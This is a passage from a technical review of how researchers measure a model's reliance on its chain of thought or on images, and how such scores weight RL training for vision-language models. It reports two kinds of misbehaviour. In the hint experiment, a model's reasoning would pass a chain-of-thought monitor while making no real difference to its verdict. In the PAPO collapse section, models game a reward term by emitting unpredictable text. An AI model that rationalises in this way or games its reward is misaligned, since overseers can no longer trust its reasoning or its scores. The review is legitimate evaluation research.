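| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.997 |

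In the first row, the model is still 90% sure of its answer without any reasoning, yet the score is close to its maximum. In the second row, removing the reasoning makes the answer ten times less likely, but the score is much lower. This happens because the formula uses only the ratio of the two log-probabilities, which becomes enormous when *p* is close to 1. To score 0.98, the second answer's probability would have to fall from 0.5 to about 10⁻³².

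Reasoning models will usually resemble the first row, because the last lines of a chain of thought nearly always state the answer and the model only has to copy it. Tiny differences between near-certain probabilities can therefore determine the score. If the software rounds *p* to exactly 1, the score is 1 however little the probability drops without the reasoning. Training that makes a model slightly more certain after reasoning could also raise its Necessity without changing how much it relies on the reasoning. Researchers should report the plain gap and both probabilities alongside the normalised score.

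Neither a large plain gap nor high Necessity rules out rationalisation, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose that without reasoning, a model is split evenly between 25 and 20. When it reasons, it happens to write 25 in its first sentence, makes up a justification, and ends up 99.9% sure. Removing the chain brings the probability back to 0.50, so Necessity is 0.997. The chain determined the answer because it recorded which number the model had picked, but the reasons in it may have played no part. High Necessity is even weaker evidence against rationalisation than a large gap, since the model in the first row scores 0.98 although it was already 90% sure of its answer without reasoning.

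### Requested and forced answers

Measuring how much a model depends on its written reasoning requires a comparison in which it answers without reasoning in writing, and this can be hard to arrange. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

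Many models reason even when asked not to. With the strictest wording, which forbade showing any working under any circumstances, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time. With the standard request, a language model acting as judge found a real step towards the solution in only 44 to 68% of the long answers, depending on the benchmark. But the long answers were much more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On the competition problems of MATH-500, 38.0% of the long answers were right, against 17.7% of the forced answers and 46.9% of answers after a full chain of thought.

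The effect was very large for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models in the study, which ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, its accuracy with a chain of thought was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. Its requested answers were long on 79% of the questions. If those long answers already contain the full benefit of reasoning, a chain of thought should add only 21% of the 16.0 points, or 3.4 points, which is close to the 2.7 observed.

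The choice of comparison also changes which models seem to depend most on reasoning. For about one in five pairs of models, the two comparisons disagreed about which model gained more. The choice also affects claims about scale. On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy without a chain of thought was associated with 1.07 points more gain when answers were forced, but only 0.03 points more when they were requested. Better models can therefore gain more from writing on hard problems, but a comparison that still lets them reason hides this pattern.

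Scoring a fixed answer, as Necessity does, resembles the forced comparison because the model cannot write any reasoning before the scored tokens. However, the score also depends on how likely the model is to write working before it answers. Suppose a model told not to reason still has a 76% chance of starting with some working, and answers "25" in 95% of the remaining cases. The probability of "25" as the first word is then 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228, and the gap from 0.999 is 1.48 nats. Most of this gap comes from the model's tendency to write working first, since its direct answers are still "25" 95% of the time. If the researcher supplies an opening such as "The answer is" in both runs, the probability in the ablated run may rise to 0.95 and the gap shrink to 0.05 nats.

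Supplying the opening can also change how some models answer. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. They recommend reporting how the direct answers were obtained and how often they were long. Researchers can no longer switch off reasoning in several current flagship models, so they have to choose between these two comparisons.

### Corrupting one step at a time

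Removing the whole chain doesn't reveal which steps mattered. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into a single step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then delete all later steps and measure how the model's preference for the correct answer changes. The margin *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. Their score, called Normalized Logit Difference Decay or NLDD, is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

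$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A score of 50 means that the error halved the margin, and a negative score means that the margin grew.

Dividing by the clean margin makes scores comparable between models. The researchers first divide each margin by a constant that describes how widely a model's logits vary, for the same purpose, but this has no effect because the constant cancels out of the numerator and denominator. Dividing by the clean margin also inflates the score when the full run is unsure, the reverse of what happens with Necessity. A fall from 0.2 to 0 scores 100, while a fall from 10 to 5 scores only 50.

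Ye's team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of three tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), logical deduction (PrOntoQA) and matching brackets (Dyck). On GSM8K, the average score was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, Gemma was right 99% of the time but scored −52, so errors introduced into its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye's team concludes that this reasoning was rationalisation. The wording of the task may also have affected the score, because the answers are "True" or "False" and the paper's example of a corruption changes "every" to "no". If a negated sentence makes the model more likely to answer "False", the margin will grow on every question whose correct answer is "False".

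The best-known result is a "reasoning horizon", the step at which the average score peaks. The paper places it at 70 to 85% of the chain's length and suggests that developers could cut off what comes after it. But the positions it lists for each model and task are more spread out. As percentages of the chain, they are:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 75% | 63% | 75% |
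| Dyck | 12 | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Only three of the nine are between 70 and 85%. In two cases the peak is the very last step, which leaves nothing to cut. (The paper's text counts six steps for GSM8K instead of eight, but this doesn't bring more of them into the range.)

Deleting the later steps also makes the peak hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the model relied little on the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough. A high score near the end is also ambiguous, because the model may simply be copying a wrong total from the last remaining line. Correcting for this would require keeping the later steps or letting the model write new ones.

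### Resampling from a partial trace

Resampling lets the model write new steps. The researcher cuts the chain after a certain step, has the model finish it many times, and records how often it reaches the original answer. Doing the same from just before that step shows how much the step changed the odds. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the difference the step's advantage, as in reinforcement learning:

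$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability once step *a* has been added. In one geometry solution, a step in which the model questioned its coordinates for point A raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step with similar wording, in which the model considered that it might have made an error, had no effect.

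This method measures something closer to a total effect, because it includes how a step changes the text that follows. It also conditions the model only on its own writing, so blank or off-topic input can't affect the result. But it takes a lot of computation. At the 50 continuations per step that Du's team used, a chain of 300 steps would need 15,000. Even then, the difference between two estimated probabilities near one half has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The team therefore looks for lasting changes across neighbouring steps instead of testing each step separately.

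Resampling and removal can give opposite results for the same chain. Qwen3-4B solved 18% of the alternating-string puzzles without reasoning and 100% with it, so it needed its reasoning to solve most of them. But if every continuation succeeds from every point in the chain, each step has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues accept that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

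The same point affects one of their conclusions. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off. They take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the continuations they counted include all the reasoning still to come. A high probability at the start shows that the model will reliably reach the right answer, but it may need every line of its reasoning to do so.

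A related method has the model write something different at a given point and measures the effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that, by this measure, sentences that state plans or express uncertainty mattered more than sentences that carry out calculations. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that models often bring a removed idea back a few sentences later, so it also measures a sentence's importance with its content absent from the whole trace. Otherwise, a sentence can look unimportant only because the model restated its content, much as a second copy of a document hides the effect of removing the first.

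The most useful result for safety may come from a test in which Du's team added a hint to the prompt. The test used 100 stories in which most people judged the author to be in the wrong, and the hint suggested the opposite verdict. Adding the hint reduced the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with at least one step that clearly changed the odds of the final answer from 58% to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. A response that discloses using the hint would pass a monitor that looks for a mention of it, but resampling shows that the reasoning around that disclosure usually made no difference to the verdict.

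## Using the score to choose training examples and weight tokens

The score from comparing two runs can also be used to choose which examples a model learns from, or how much each token counts in training. In the methods below, the model still trains to predict a caption or reach a correct answer, and it gets no reward for a high score.

### Keeping the data that an input helps to predict

An early method of this kind taught a language model to use tools such as a calculator. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the next few words easier to predict. With *L* as the loss on those words, a call stays in the training data if

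$$\min\big(L(\text{no call}),\; L(\text{call without result})\big) - L(\text{call with result}) \ge \tau$$

The second term in the minimum matters because the wording of a call can reveal part of the answer. Suppose a text about the triangle continues with "25", which has a probability of 0.30 with no call, 0.35 after a call that contains the calculation but not its result, and 0.95 after a call that contains both. The filter scores the result at log(0.95/0.35), or 1.00 nat, rather than the 1.15 nats it would get from a comparison with no call.

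Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Selective Training for Large Vision Language Models via Visual Information Gain*, filter picture-and-answer data in a similar way. Their models have learned to connect pictures to words from captions but haven't yet trained on instructions. For each of about 625,000 examples, they compute the average gap per answer token between the original picture and a blurred one, then keep the 70% of examples with the highest averages. Within those examples, the model trains only on tokens whose own gap is at least as large as the lowest average kept. It still receives the other tokens as context.

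They tested this on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained on better captions. The last two columns compare the models' results after ordinary and selective training. MMVet tests a mix of visual skills, and CHAIR here is the share of descriptions that mention an object missing from the picture.

| Model | All answer tokens | In kept examples | Trained on | MMVet accuracy | CHAIR (lower is better) |
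|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.6M | 51.2M | 38.5M | 28.6 → 32.7 | 52.9 → 47.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 58.6M | 28.9M | 12.1M | 36.2 → 36.9 | 52.0 → 48.2 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 60.3M | 49.3M | 39.2M | 33.2 → 35.5 | 28.1 → 25.7 |

All three models matched or beat ordinary training on every benchmark, and the 13B model did so with 79% fewer training tokens.

Filtering with either LLaVA model's scores removed about 188,000 examples from the same dataset, but the removed answers averaged about 40 tokens with the 7B model's scores and about 158 with the 13B model's. The two sets of scores therefore differ on which examples need the picture, so Lee and Hwang's suggestion to reuse scores for other versions of a model looks risky.

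A comparison on LLaVA-1.5 7B separates the effects of the two steps. Higher scores are better on the first two benchmarks, and lower scores are better on the last two, which measure made-up content.

| Training data | LLaVA-Wild | MMBench | CHAIR | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 59.0 | 65.5 | 52.9 | 71.3 |
| Random 70% of examples | 56.9 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 74.5 |
| Top 70% of examples by score | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 68.1 |
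| Top 70%, and only tokens above the threshold | 61.2 | 66.3 | 49.1 | 61.8 |

Choosing examples by score beat choosing them at random on all four benchmarks. It beat training on the full data only on the two measures of made-up content, although Lee and Hwang write that it did so on all four. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored almost eight points lower than the full data. Adding the token filter recovered those points, but it's unclear why, because no run dropped the same number of tokens at random. The results also vary somewhat between evaluations, with the full method scoring 49.1 on CHAIR here and 47.0 in the main comparison.

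### Weighting captions with a text-only model

Captions from the web contain much that no picture could show. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, checked 100 of them by hand and found that only 31.3% of the words related to the image. Their method, PRIOR, keeps every caption but gives each token a weight of

$$w_t = 1 - p_{\text{text}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

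where *p*<sub>text</sub> is the probability from a separate language model that has trained on captions without pictures. PRIOR then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each caption.

The weights are meant to favor words that describe the picture, since these are hard to guess without it, but they also favor other words that are hard to guess. In a caption about a vase "crafted by artisan Mikhail Vorontsov", the name "Mikhail" gets a weight of 0.98, while "ceramic" gets 0.55. Prices and street addresses also get high weights. A log-probability gap would distinguish words that the picture makes easier to predict from words that are hard to guess even with it. If "Mikhail" has a probability of 0.02 with or without the photograph, its gap is zero. In another of the paper's captions, "mahogany" has a weight of 0.85, so its text-only probability is 0.15. If the photograph of the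 chair raises that to 0.60, the gap is 1.39 nats.

At the start of training, PRIOR's text-only weight has an advantage over a gap because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to interpret pictures. A model that can't yet interpret them has gaps near zero for nearly all words, including those it most needs to learn. This advantage may be why PRIOR works despite the misplaced weight on names. Lee and Hwang avoid the near-zero gaps by computing gaps only after the caption stage.

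Chen and colleagues tested PRIOR on a model that combines a CLIP image encoder with Llama-3.2-3B, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama without a separate image encoder. They report average relative improvements of 19% and 8%, respectively, over ordinary caption training. More than half of the 19% comes from one benchmark, MME-Perception, where the score rose from 576 to 918 when the models had only 20 steps of instruction training before the test. PRIOR's lead on this benchmark fell from 341 points after those 20 steps to 91 after 1,000. With 1,000 steps, the average improvement over the six benchmark scores is about 9%, still consistent across all six.

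Other ways of weighting words helped less. Giving rare words more weight raised the MME-Perception score only to 588, so PRIOR does more than pick out rare words. Replacing the separate text model with the vision-language model itself, with the picture masked, raised the score to 856. None of the methods compared weighted tokens by the gap.

### How VPPO weights tokens in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the usual problem is that one reward covers a whole response. If a model gets a geometry problem right after 300 tokens, the algorithm makes all 300 more likely, whether they report a length from the diagram or merely say "let us now consider". VPPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses visual dependency to divide up that credit:

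1. The model writes eight responses to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
2. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
3. A second pass scores the same responses with random patches of the image blacked out, which gives every token a visual dependency score.
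4. The average score of each response sets a factor, which multiplies its advantage. The factor runs from 0.9 for the lowest average in the batch to an upper limit that varies from batch to batch.
5. Within each response, only the 40% of tokens with the highest scores contribute to the update.

If the upper limit is 1.1, for example, the advantage of a right response is between 1.56 and 1.91, depending on how much it relied on the image. A wrong response gets between −0.52 and −0.64, with the largest penalty for the one that relied on the image most. The score therefore changes how much the model learns from a response, but the reward alone determines whether that response becomes more or less likely.

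Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 visual reasoning problems. Their baseline is DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives all tokens in a response the same advantage and skips questions that the model answers correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks, most of which test mathematics.

| Training | Average accuracy |
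|---|---|
| DAPO on all tokens | 55.0% |
| Random 40% of tokens | 54.8% |
| 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 56.0% |
| 40% of tokens with the highest visual dependency | 57.1% |
| All tokens, with responses reweighted by average score | 56.3% |
| Full VPPO | 57.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 19.2 points is over the untrained model's 38.3%, and DAPO alone achieves 16.7 of those points. VPPO adds the other 2.5 points at this size. At 32 billion parameters, it adds 1.1 points to DAPO, raising accuracy from 63.5% to 64.6%.

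### What the random and entropy controls establish

Training on a random 40% of tokens brought no gain, so VPPO's improvement can't come simply from training on fewer tokens. This result also weakens a theoretical argument by Huang and colleagues. They derive that VPPO reduces the variance of the updates to roughly *k* times that of ordinary training, where *k* is the share of tokens kept, if the factor on each response stays close to 1. But this formula depends only on how many tokens the method keeps, so it predicts the same reduction for a random 40%. Lower variance therefore can't be the whole reason for VPPO's improvement.

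The entropy runs test another explanation. Earlier work on text-only models found it useful to train on tokens where the model is uncertain, because they often mark where the reasoning can go in different directions. Huang and colleagues tried this with four different shares of tokens, and the best scored 1.1 points lower than selection by visual dependency. They attribute the difference to tokens such as "25". The model is confident about a number once it has read it from the diagram, so the token's entropy is low even though it depends on the diagram.

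These controls leave open whether the selected tokens matter because they depend on the image. A token whose likelihood changes when the image is damaged may also change when part of the question is missing. Digits and the names of shapes score high, and they may be the right tokens to train on in mathematics whether or not they depend on the image. Two further runs could test this. One would select the tokens most affected by deleting words from the question, and the other would select numbers and geometric terms.

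The differences are also small for single training runs. On the MMK12 benchmark, keeping only the high-dependency tokens lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 80.9%, and every entropy run lowered it too. Later papers, including *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026), have retrained both DAPO and VPPO at 7 billion parameters as baselines for their own methods. Their benchmarks differ, so only the lead of one method over the other is roughly comparable across papers.

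| Trained by | Training data | DAPO | VPPO | VPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ViRL39K | 55.0% | 57.5% | 2.5 |
| *Not All Tokens See Equally* | ViRL39K | 52.7% | 54.1% | 1.4 |
| Li and colleagues | ViRL39K | 50.6% | 60.8% | 10.2 |
| Cho and colleagues | Geometry3K | 41.96% | 42.01% | 0.05 |

The 10.2-point lead is probably due more to a poor baseline than to VPPO. DAPO scores 55.6% on the MathVerse benchmark in that paper and about 68% in the first two. *Not All Tokens See Equally* reports that DAPO's accuracy collapsed late in training at this size, and takes its DAPO results from before the collapse. Li and colleagues may have used a version from after the collapse. At the other extreme, Cho and colleagues trained on only 2,101 problems for 16 steps, which may be too little for the weighting to have an effect.

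### Smoother weights

VPPO gives every token in a response a weight of either 0 or 1, apart from the factor for the whole response. Later methods use the size of the score as well. PGPO, from *Not All Tokens See Equally*, compresses each score *s* to log(1 + *s*) and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1 within each response. Calling the rescaled score *I*, the weight is

$$w(I) = \begin{cases} I/\tau & \text{if } I < \tau \\[4pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{I-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } I \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

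with τ = 0.4 and β = 2. A final step scales the weights to average 1, so the response as a whole keeps its original advantage.

PRPO, from Li and colleagues, has two further aims. It starts from their robust score, which discounts brittle tokens. It also gives every token some weight, because they worry that a model trained almost entirely on visual words will get worse at the reasoning between them. An S-shaped curve turns the robust score *x* into a weight:

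$$w(x) = m + \frac{M - m}{1 + e^{-k(x-\mu)}}$$

The weight is meant to run from *m* = 0.1 for words that don't depend on the image to *M* = 4 for those that do. The steepness *k* is 2, and the midpoint μ is the 25th percentile of the scores. The example below shows the weights under each rule for an invented response of five tokens, none of them brittle.

| Token's score | VPPO | PGPO | PRPO as printed |
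|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.05 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.47 | 2.34 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.87 |
| 2.00 | 1 | 3.37 | 3.92 |

The printed PRPO formula only weakly suppresses tokens that don't depend on the image, giving them half the weight of the most dependent token rather than a fortieth. Most scores are below 0.1, so the midpoint is close to zero, and the curve is too gentle to drop to 0.1 over such a short distance. The software may rescale the scores first. That would explain why, in one of the paper's experiments, moving the midpoint from the 25th to the 40th percentile lowered average accuracy from 61.9% to 47.2%, since the move would hardly change the weights if the scores were unscaled. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code for this rescaling.

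Both papers report gains over VPPO, but the evidence for any particular curve is weak. PGPO's average is higher than VPPO's by 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.7 points at 3 billion. Changing PGPO's settings affects accuracy by more than that. Over six combinations of τ and β on the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MathVerse ranged from 56.1% to 62.1%, and two of the six were worse than DAPO's 58.8%. PRPO leads VPPO by 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters in its own paper, but its average lead on the six benchmarks the papers share is only about 0.5 points when measured against the figures Huang and colleagues published for VPPO.

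*Not All Tokens See Equally* also tests the two halves of its rule separately. Reducing the weight of low-scoring tokens without boosting the others raised accuracy on MathVerse from 58.8% to 60.3%, while boosting alone raised it to 59.0%. The paper concludes that reducing the influence of irrelevant words is more important than amplifying the visual ones. But if both variants kept the final rescaling, each raised some weights and lowered others. They would then differ mainly in the contrast between high and low weights, since with boosting alone the highest weight is at most three times the lowest, and with reduction alone the lowest is zero. The result may just mean that more contrast is better, up to a point.

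### Training on tokens that the image makes less likely

*Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) trains on tokens that the image makes less likely, which seems to contradict the other approaches. This is reasonable when the text is a reference answer. Suppose the answer correctly calls a bus orange, but the photograph makes the model more confident that the bus is red. The gap for "orange" is negative, so Lee and Hwang's filter will probably discard the token. But the model has misread the picture, and training on that token could correct the mistake.

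A negative gap can also mean that the reference answer is wrong, in which case training on the token would teach the model to ignore the input. Which explanation is more common depends on the quality of the data.

The approaches may conflict less than they seem to. If VPPO, PGPO and PRPO use the single-token estimate of KL divergence, which ignores the sign of the gap, their gains might come partly from tokens that the image made less likely. Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model on equal numbers of tokens, one with only positive gaps, one with only negative gaps and one with both.

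### Whether better accuracy means better perception

These papers tend to treat higher accuracy as evidence that training improved the model's perception and that the score identified the right tokens. *Not All Tokens See Equally* also reports that average visual dependency keeps rising during training with PGPO, while it levels off with DAPO. But that measurement uses the same score that guided the training, and a model can depend more on a picture without reading it more accurately, so an independent test of perception is better evidence.

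Lee and Hwang ran one such test, giving LLaVA-1.5 7B photographs and questions along with a description that contradicted the picture. Accuracy was 32.1% after ordinary training and 42.3% after selective training. Without the false description, the two were almost equal, at 77.9% and 78.2%. Selective training made the model rely more on the picture when the text contradicted it, but the nearly equal scores on ordinary questions give no sign that it improved the model's ability to recognize what a picture shows.

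Cho and colleagues test perception more directly, with checklists of simple questions about what a diagram shows. One question, for example, asks what length is marked on a certain side, which requires no calculation. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one each with GRPO (the simpler algorithm on which DAPO builds), VPPO, PAPO (which rewards the score directly), and their own method, MSPO. They collected 12 answers from each version to each of 943 checklist questions on geometry problems outside the training set.

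From the eighth of 16 training steps onward, the model trained with MSPO gave more correct answers than those trained with the other three methods. It finished with 7,084 correct out of 11,316 (62.6%), against 61.1% for PAPO. MSPO has an obvious advantage here because it uses similar checklists to train the part of the model that encodes the picture. Its lead was still only 1.5 points, which suggests that 16 steps don't change perception much under any of these methods.

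Their accuracy results for the same model make it harder still to infer better perception from better answers:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average accuracy over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.20% |
| VPPO | 35.38% |
| PAPO | 35.50% |
| GRPO with the image encoder frozen | 35.87% |
| MSPO | 37.21% |

Plain GRPO did better than VPPO and PAPO when the researchers froze its image encoder. So a larger gain than VPPO's or PAPO's can arise without a visual score or any improvement in the encoder, although the rest of the model could still have learned to use the encoder's output better.

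The same paper contains better evidence that the score itself identifies tokens that depend on what the model read in the diagram. Cho and colleagues took finished solutions to geometry problems and selected the 3% of reasoning tokens with the highest visual dependency. They replaced the diagram with the model's own checklist answers as text, such as the length of a side. In a second run, they altered those answers, for example by changing a length by 1. The alteration changed the predictions for the selected tokens over 17 times as much as for the other tokens. The selected tokens were also about 46% more likely with the original answers than with the altered ones, and the original answers made them more likely in 239 of 282 problems.

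The direction of the change matters because tokens that are merely sensitive to any disturbance would not be expected to favour the original answers. However, those answers were the model's own, including its mistakes. When one was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct answer in the altered version. The test therefore supports the claim that high-scoring tokens depend on the model's reading of the diagram, whether or not that reading is correct.

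It also shows that such tokens are rare, since the selected 3% held 74% of the total visual dependency score. VPPO trains on 40% of tokens, so if its scores are similarly concentrated, most of the tokens it keeps hardly depend on the image.

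## Using the score as a reward or training objective

VPPO uses the score to decide how much a model learns from each response and token. Other methods train a model to raise the score itself, or reward it for a picture region, search result, citation or thought that raises the likelihood of some text. These methods are riskier because the score can rise without the model using the input any better.

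### Two ways to widen the gap

The log-probability gap widens if the full run gets better, but also if the ablated run gets worse. The invented numbers below show the probability of the correct answer, "25", before training and after two possible updates.

| Invented example | With diagram | Without diagram | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Update A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
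| Update B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

A reward based on the gap between the correct answer's likelihood with and without a diagram can't distinguish an update that makes the model answer correctly more often with the diagram from one that only makes it worse at guessing without it. In the second case, the reward rises even though the model does exactly as well with the diagram as before.

The usual reward for correct answers doesn't prevent update B, because the model always has the picture when it writes the answers that the program checks. The reward does discourage an update that lowers the two probabilities to 0.30 and 0.10, which would also produce a gap of 1.10 nats.

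### PAPO's objective and results

Wang and colleagues designed PAPO after examining 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% of the errors to misreading the picture. GRPO rewards only the final answer, so they added a term for the difference that the picture makes. With *P* for the prediction from the full picture and *Q* for the prediction from a randomly masked one, the objective to maximise is

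$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) - \eta_1 H(P) - \eta_2 H(Q)$$

*J*<sub>GRPO</sub> is the ordinary objective, which makes correct responses more likely and limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The weight γ on the new perception term is usually 0.01 or 0.02. *H* is entropy, and the last two terms are optional penalties for spreading probability too widely.

Unlike in VPPO, each PAPO update also pushes the two predictions apart on every token, in both right and wrong responses. This makes PAPO slower too, with training steps that take 42% longer than GRPO's at 7 billion parameters.

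The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmark scores.

| Model and base algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.92% | 49.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.78% | 61.66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.40% | 55.24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.01% | 63.16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.84% | 49.30% |

Much of the gain for the 7B model with GRPO comes from one benchmark, in which the model counts objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy on it rose from 73.94% to 89.81%. The average gain over the other eight scores was 1.3 points.

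There is also some direct evidence that PAPO improves perception. Wang and colleagues report 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO. Of 60 questions that the GRPO model had misread, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly, also misread 24%, and made a different kind of error on 25%. On a separate test of reading text in images, PAPO scored about 0.9 points higher than GRPO at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

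They also tested whether PAPO makes a model pay attention to all images, even irrelevant ones, by attaching images of pure noise to text-only questions. PAPO was 1.4 points more accurate than GRPO at 3 billion parameters and 0.2 points less accurate at 7 billion, so the noise did not particularly harm PAPO.

### How training collapsed

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it long after that has stopped being useful. The results for different weights on the 3B model show how suddenly this can go wrong:

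| Weight γ on the perception term | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 47.92% |
| 0.005 | 48.55% |
| 0.01 | 49.26% |
| 0.02 | 49.92% |
| 0.04 | 34.38% |

Accuracy improved as the weight rose to 0.02, but fell far below that of plain GRPO at 0.04. Training was less stable with a fully black picture. It was also less stable with the larger model, which collapsed at 0.02 unless training included a further restraint.

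Collapsed models began some answers sensibly and then wrote unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, rated a collapsed 7B model's responses about 18% less relevant to the question than a GRPO model's. The collapsed model's scores also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the perception term by writing highly unpredictable text.

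The formula may have contributed to this. PAPO's single-token estimate of KL divergence grows as the gap moves away from zero in either direction, so maximising it pushes gaps both up and down. In the estimate's standard form, its value rises from about 16 to about 50 when a gap falls from −3 to −4 nats. The objective can therefore improve greatly when a word that the picture already makes less likely becomes less likely still. The paper prints the ratio the other way up, which produces the same exponential growth for positive gaps instead.

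As the collapse set in, the perception term fell sharply along with the reward, while entropy rose in both runs. The perception term may have fallen because the model was by then writing nearly random text, which it would do with or without the picture. The share of updates that hit the algorithm's upper limit on the size of a change also rose, which gave an early warning of the collapse.

Benchmark averages can hide this kind of damage. One 7B run with weak entropy penalties collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.35%, slightly above GRPO's 58.78%. It scored 92.50% on the counting benchmark but averaged 1.7 points less than GRPO on the other eight scores.

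### What the entropy penalties do

Wang and colleagues tried four restraints on the 7B model at a weight of 0.02:

| Restraint | Effect on the collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger limit on drifting from the starting model | Prevented | 60.42% |
| Entropy penalty on the full run | Prevented | 61.12% |
| Entropy penalty on the masked run | Only delayed | Not reported |
| Entropy penalties on both runs | Prevented | 61.66% |

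The two penalties together worked best, but even they couldn't rescue the 3B model at a weight of 0.04.

The entropy penalty on the masked run probably also counteracts changes like update B. Wang and colleagues compute this entropy from the log-probabilities of the response's own tokens, which the model wrote with the full picture, so reducing the penalty means making those tokens more likely with the masked picture. In the 7B model's best run, the penalty had a weight of 0.05. For each nat by which training lowers a token's log-probability in the masked run, the objective loses 0.05 through the penalty and gains at most 0.02 through the perception term, if the software uses the standard estimate. Lowering that log-probability then always reduces the objective overall. With the printed version of the estimate, it still raises the objective for tokens that are more than 3.5 times as likely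 with the full picture as with the masked one.

This penalty alone didn't stop the collapse, however, so a worsening masked run is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The baseline behind the 17.5% gain

PAPO's headline gain of 17.5% is the average of the relative gains on each benchmark when PAPO is added to DAPO on the 7B model. Accuracy rose from 55.01% to 63.16%. But the DAPO run without PAPO collapsed late in training, and only the PAPO run used entropy penalties to keep training stable. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the perception term from the benefit of avoiding a collapse.

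Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an entropy penalty to DAPO. They also ran GRPO and PAPO without the limit on drifting from the starting model. The results for the 7B model leave much less for the perception term to explain:

| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | PAPO accuracy | PAPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, collapsed | 55.01% | 63.16% | 8.15 |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.27% | 63.16% | 0.89 |
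| GRPO | 58.78% | 61.66% | 2.88 |
| GRPO without the drift limit | 61.30% | 61.47% | 0.17 |

The entropy penalty accounts for 7.26 of the 8.15 points. DAPO eventually collapsed even with this penalty, so a fully stable baseline might have done better. A cleaner test would keep both of PAPO's entropy penalties and set only the perception weight to zero.

The comparison by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained DAPO with a small entropy penalty and report an average accuracy of 55.0%, against 55.3% for PAPO. Their 55.0% is not comparable with the collapsed run's 55.01%, because the two papers average over different benchmarks. On the six benchmarks the papers share, the collapsed DAPO run averages 48.7%, the stabilised run 57.1% and PAPO 57.4%. PAPO therefore leads the collapsed run by 8.8 points and the stabilised run by 0.3. Huang and colleagues' PAPO figures on these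 six benchmarks match the published ones and may have been copied from them, so the two methods may not have been trained and tested under identical conditions.

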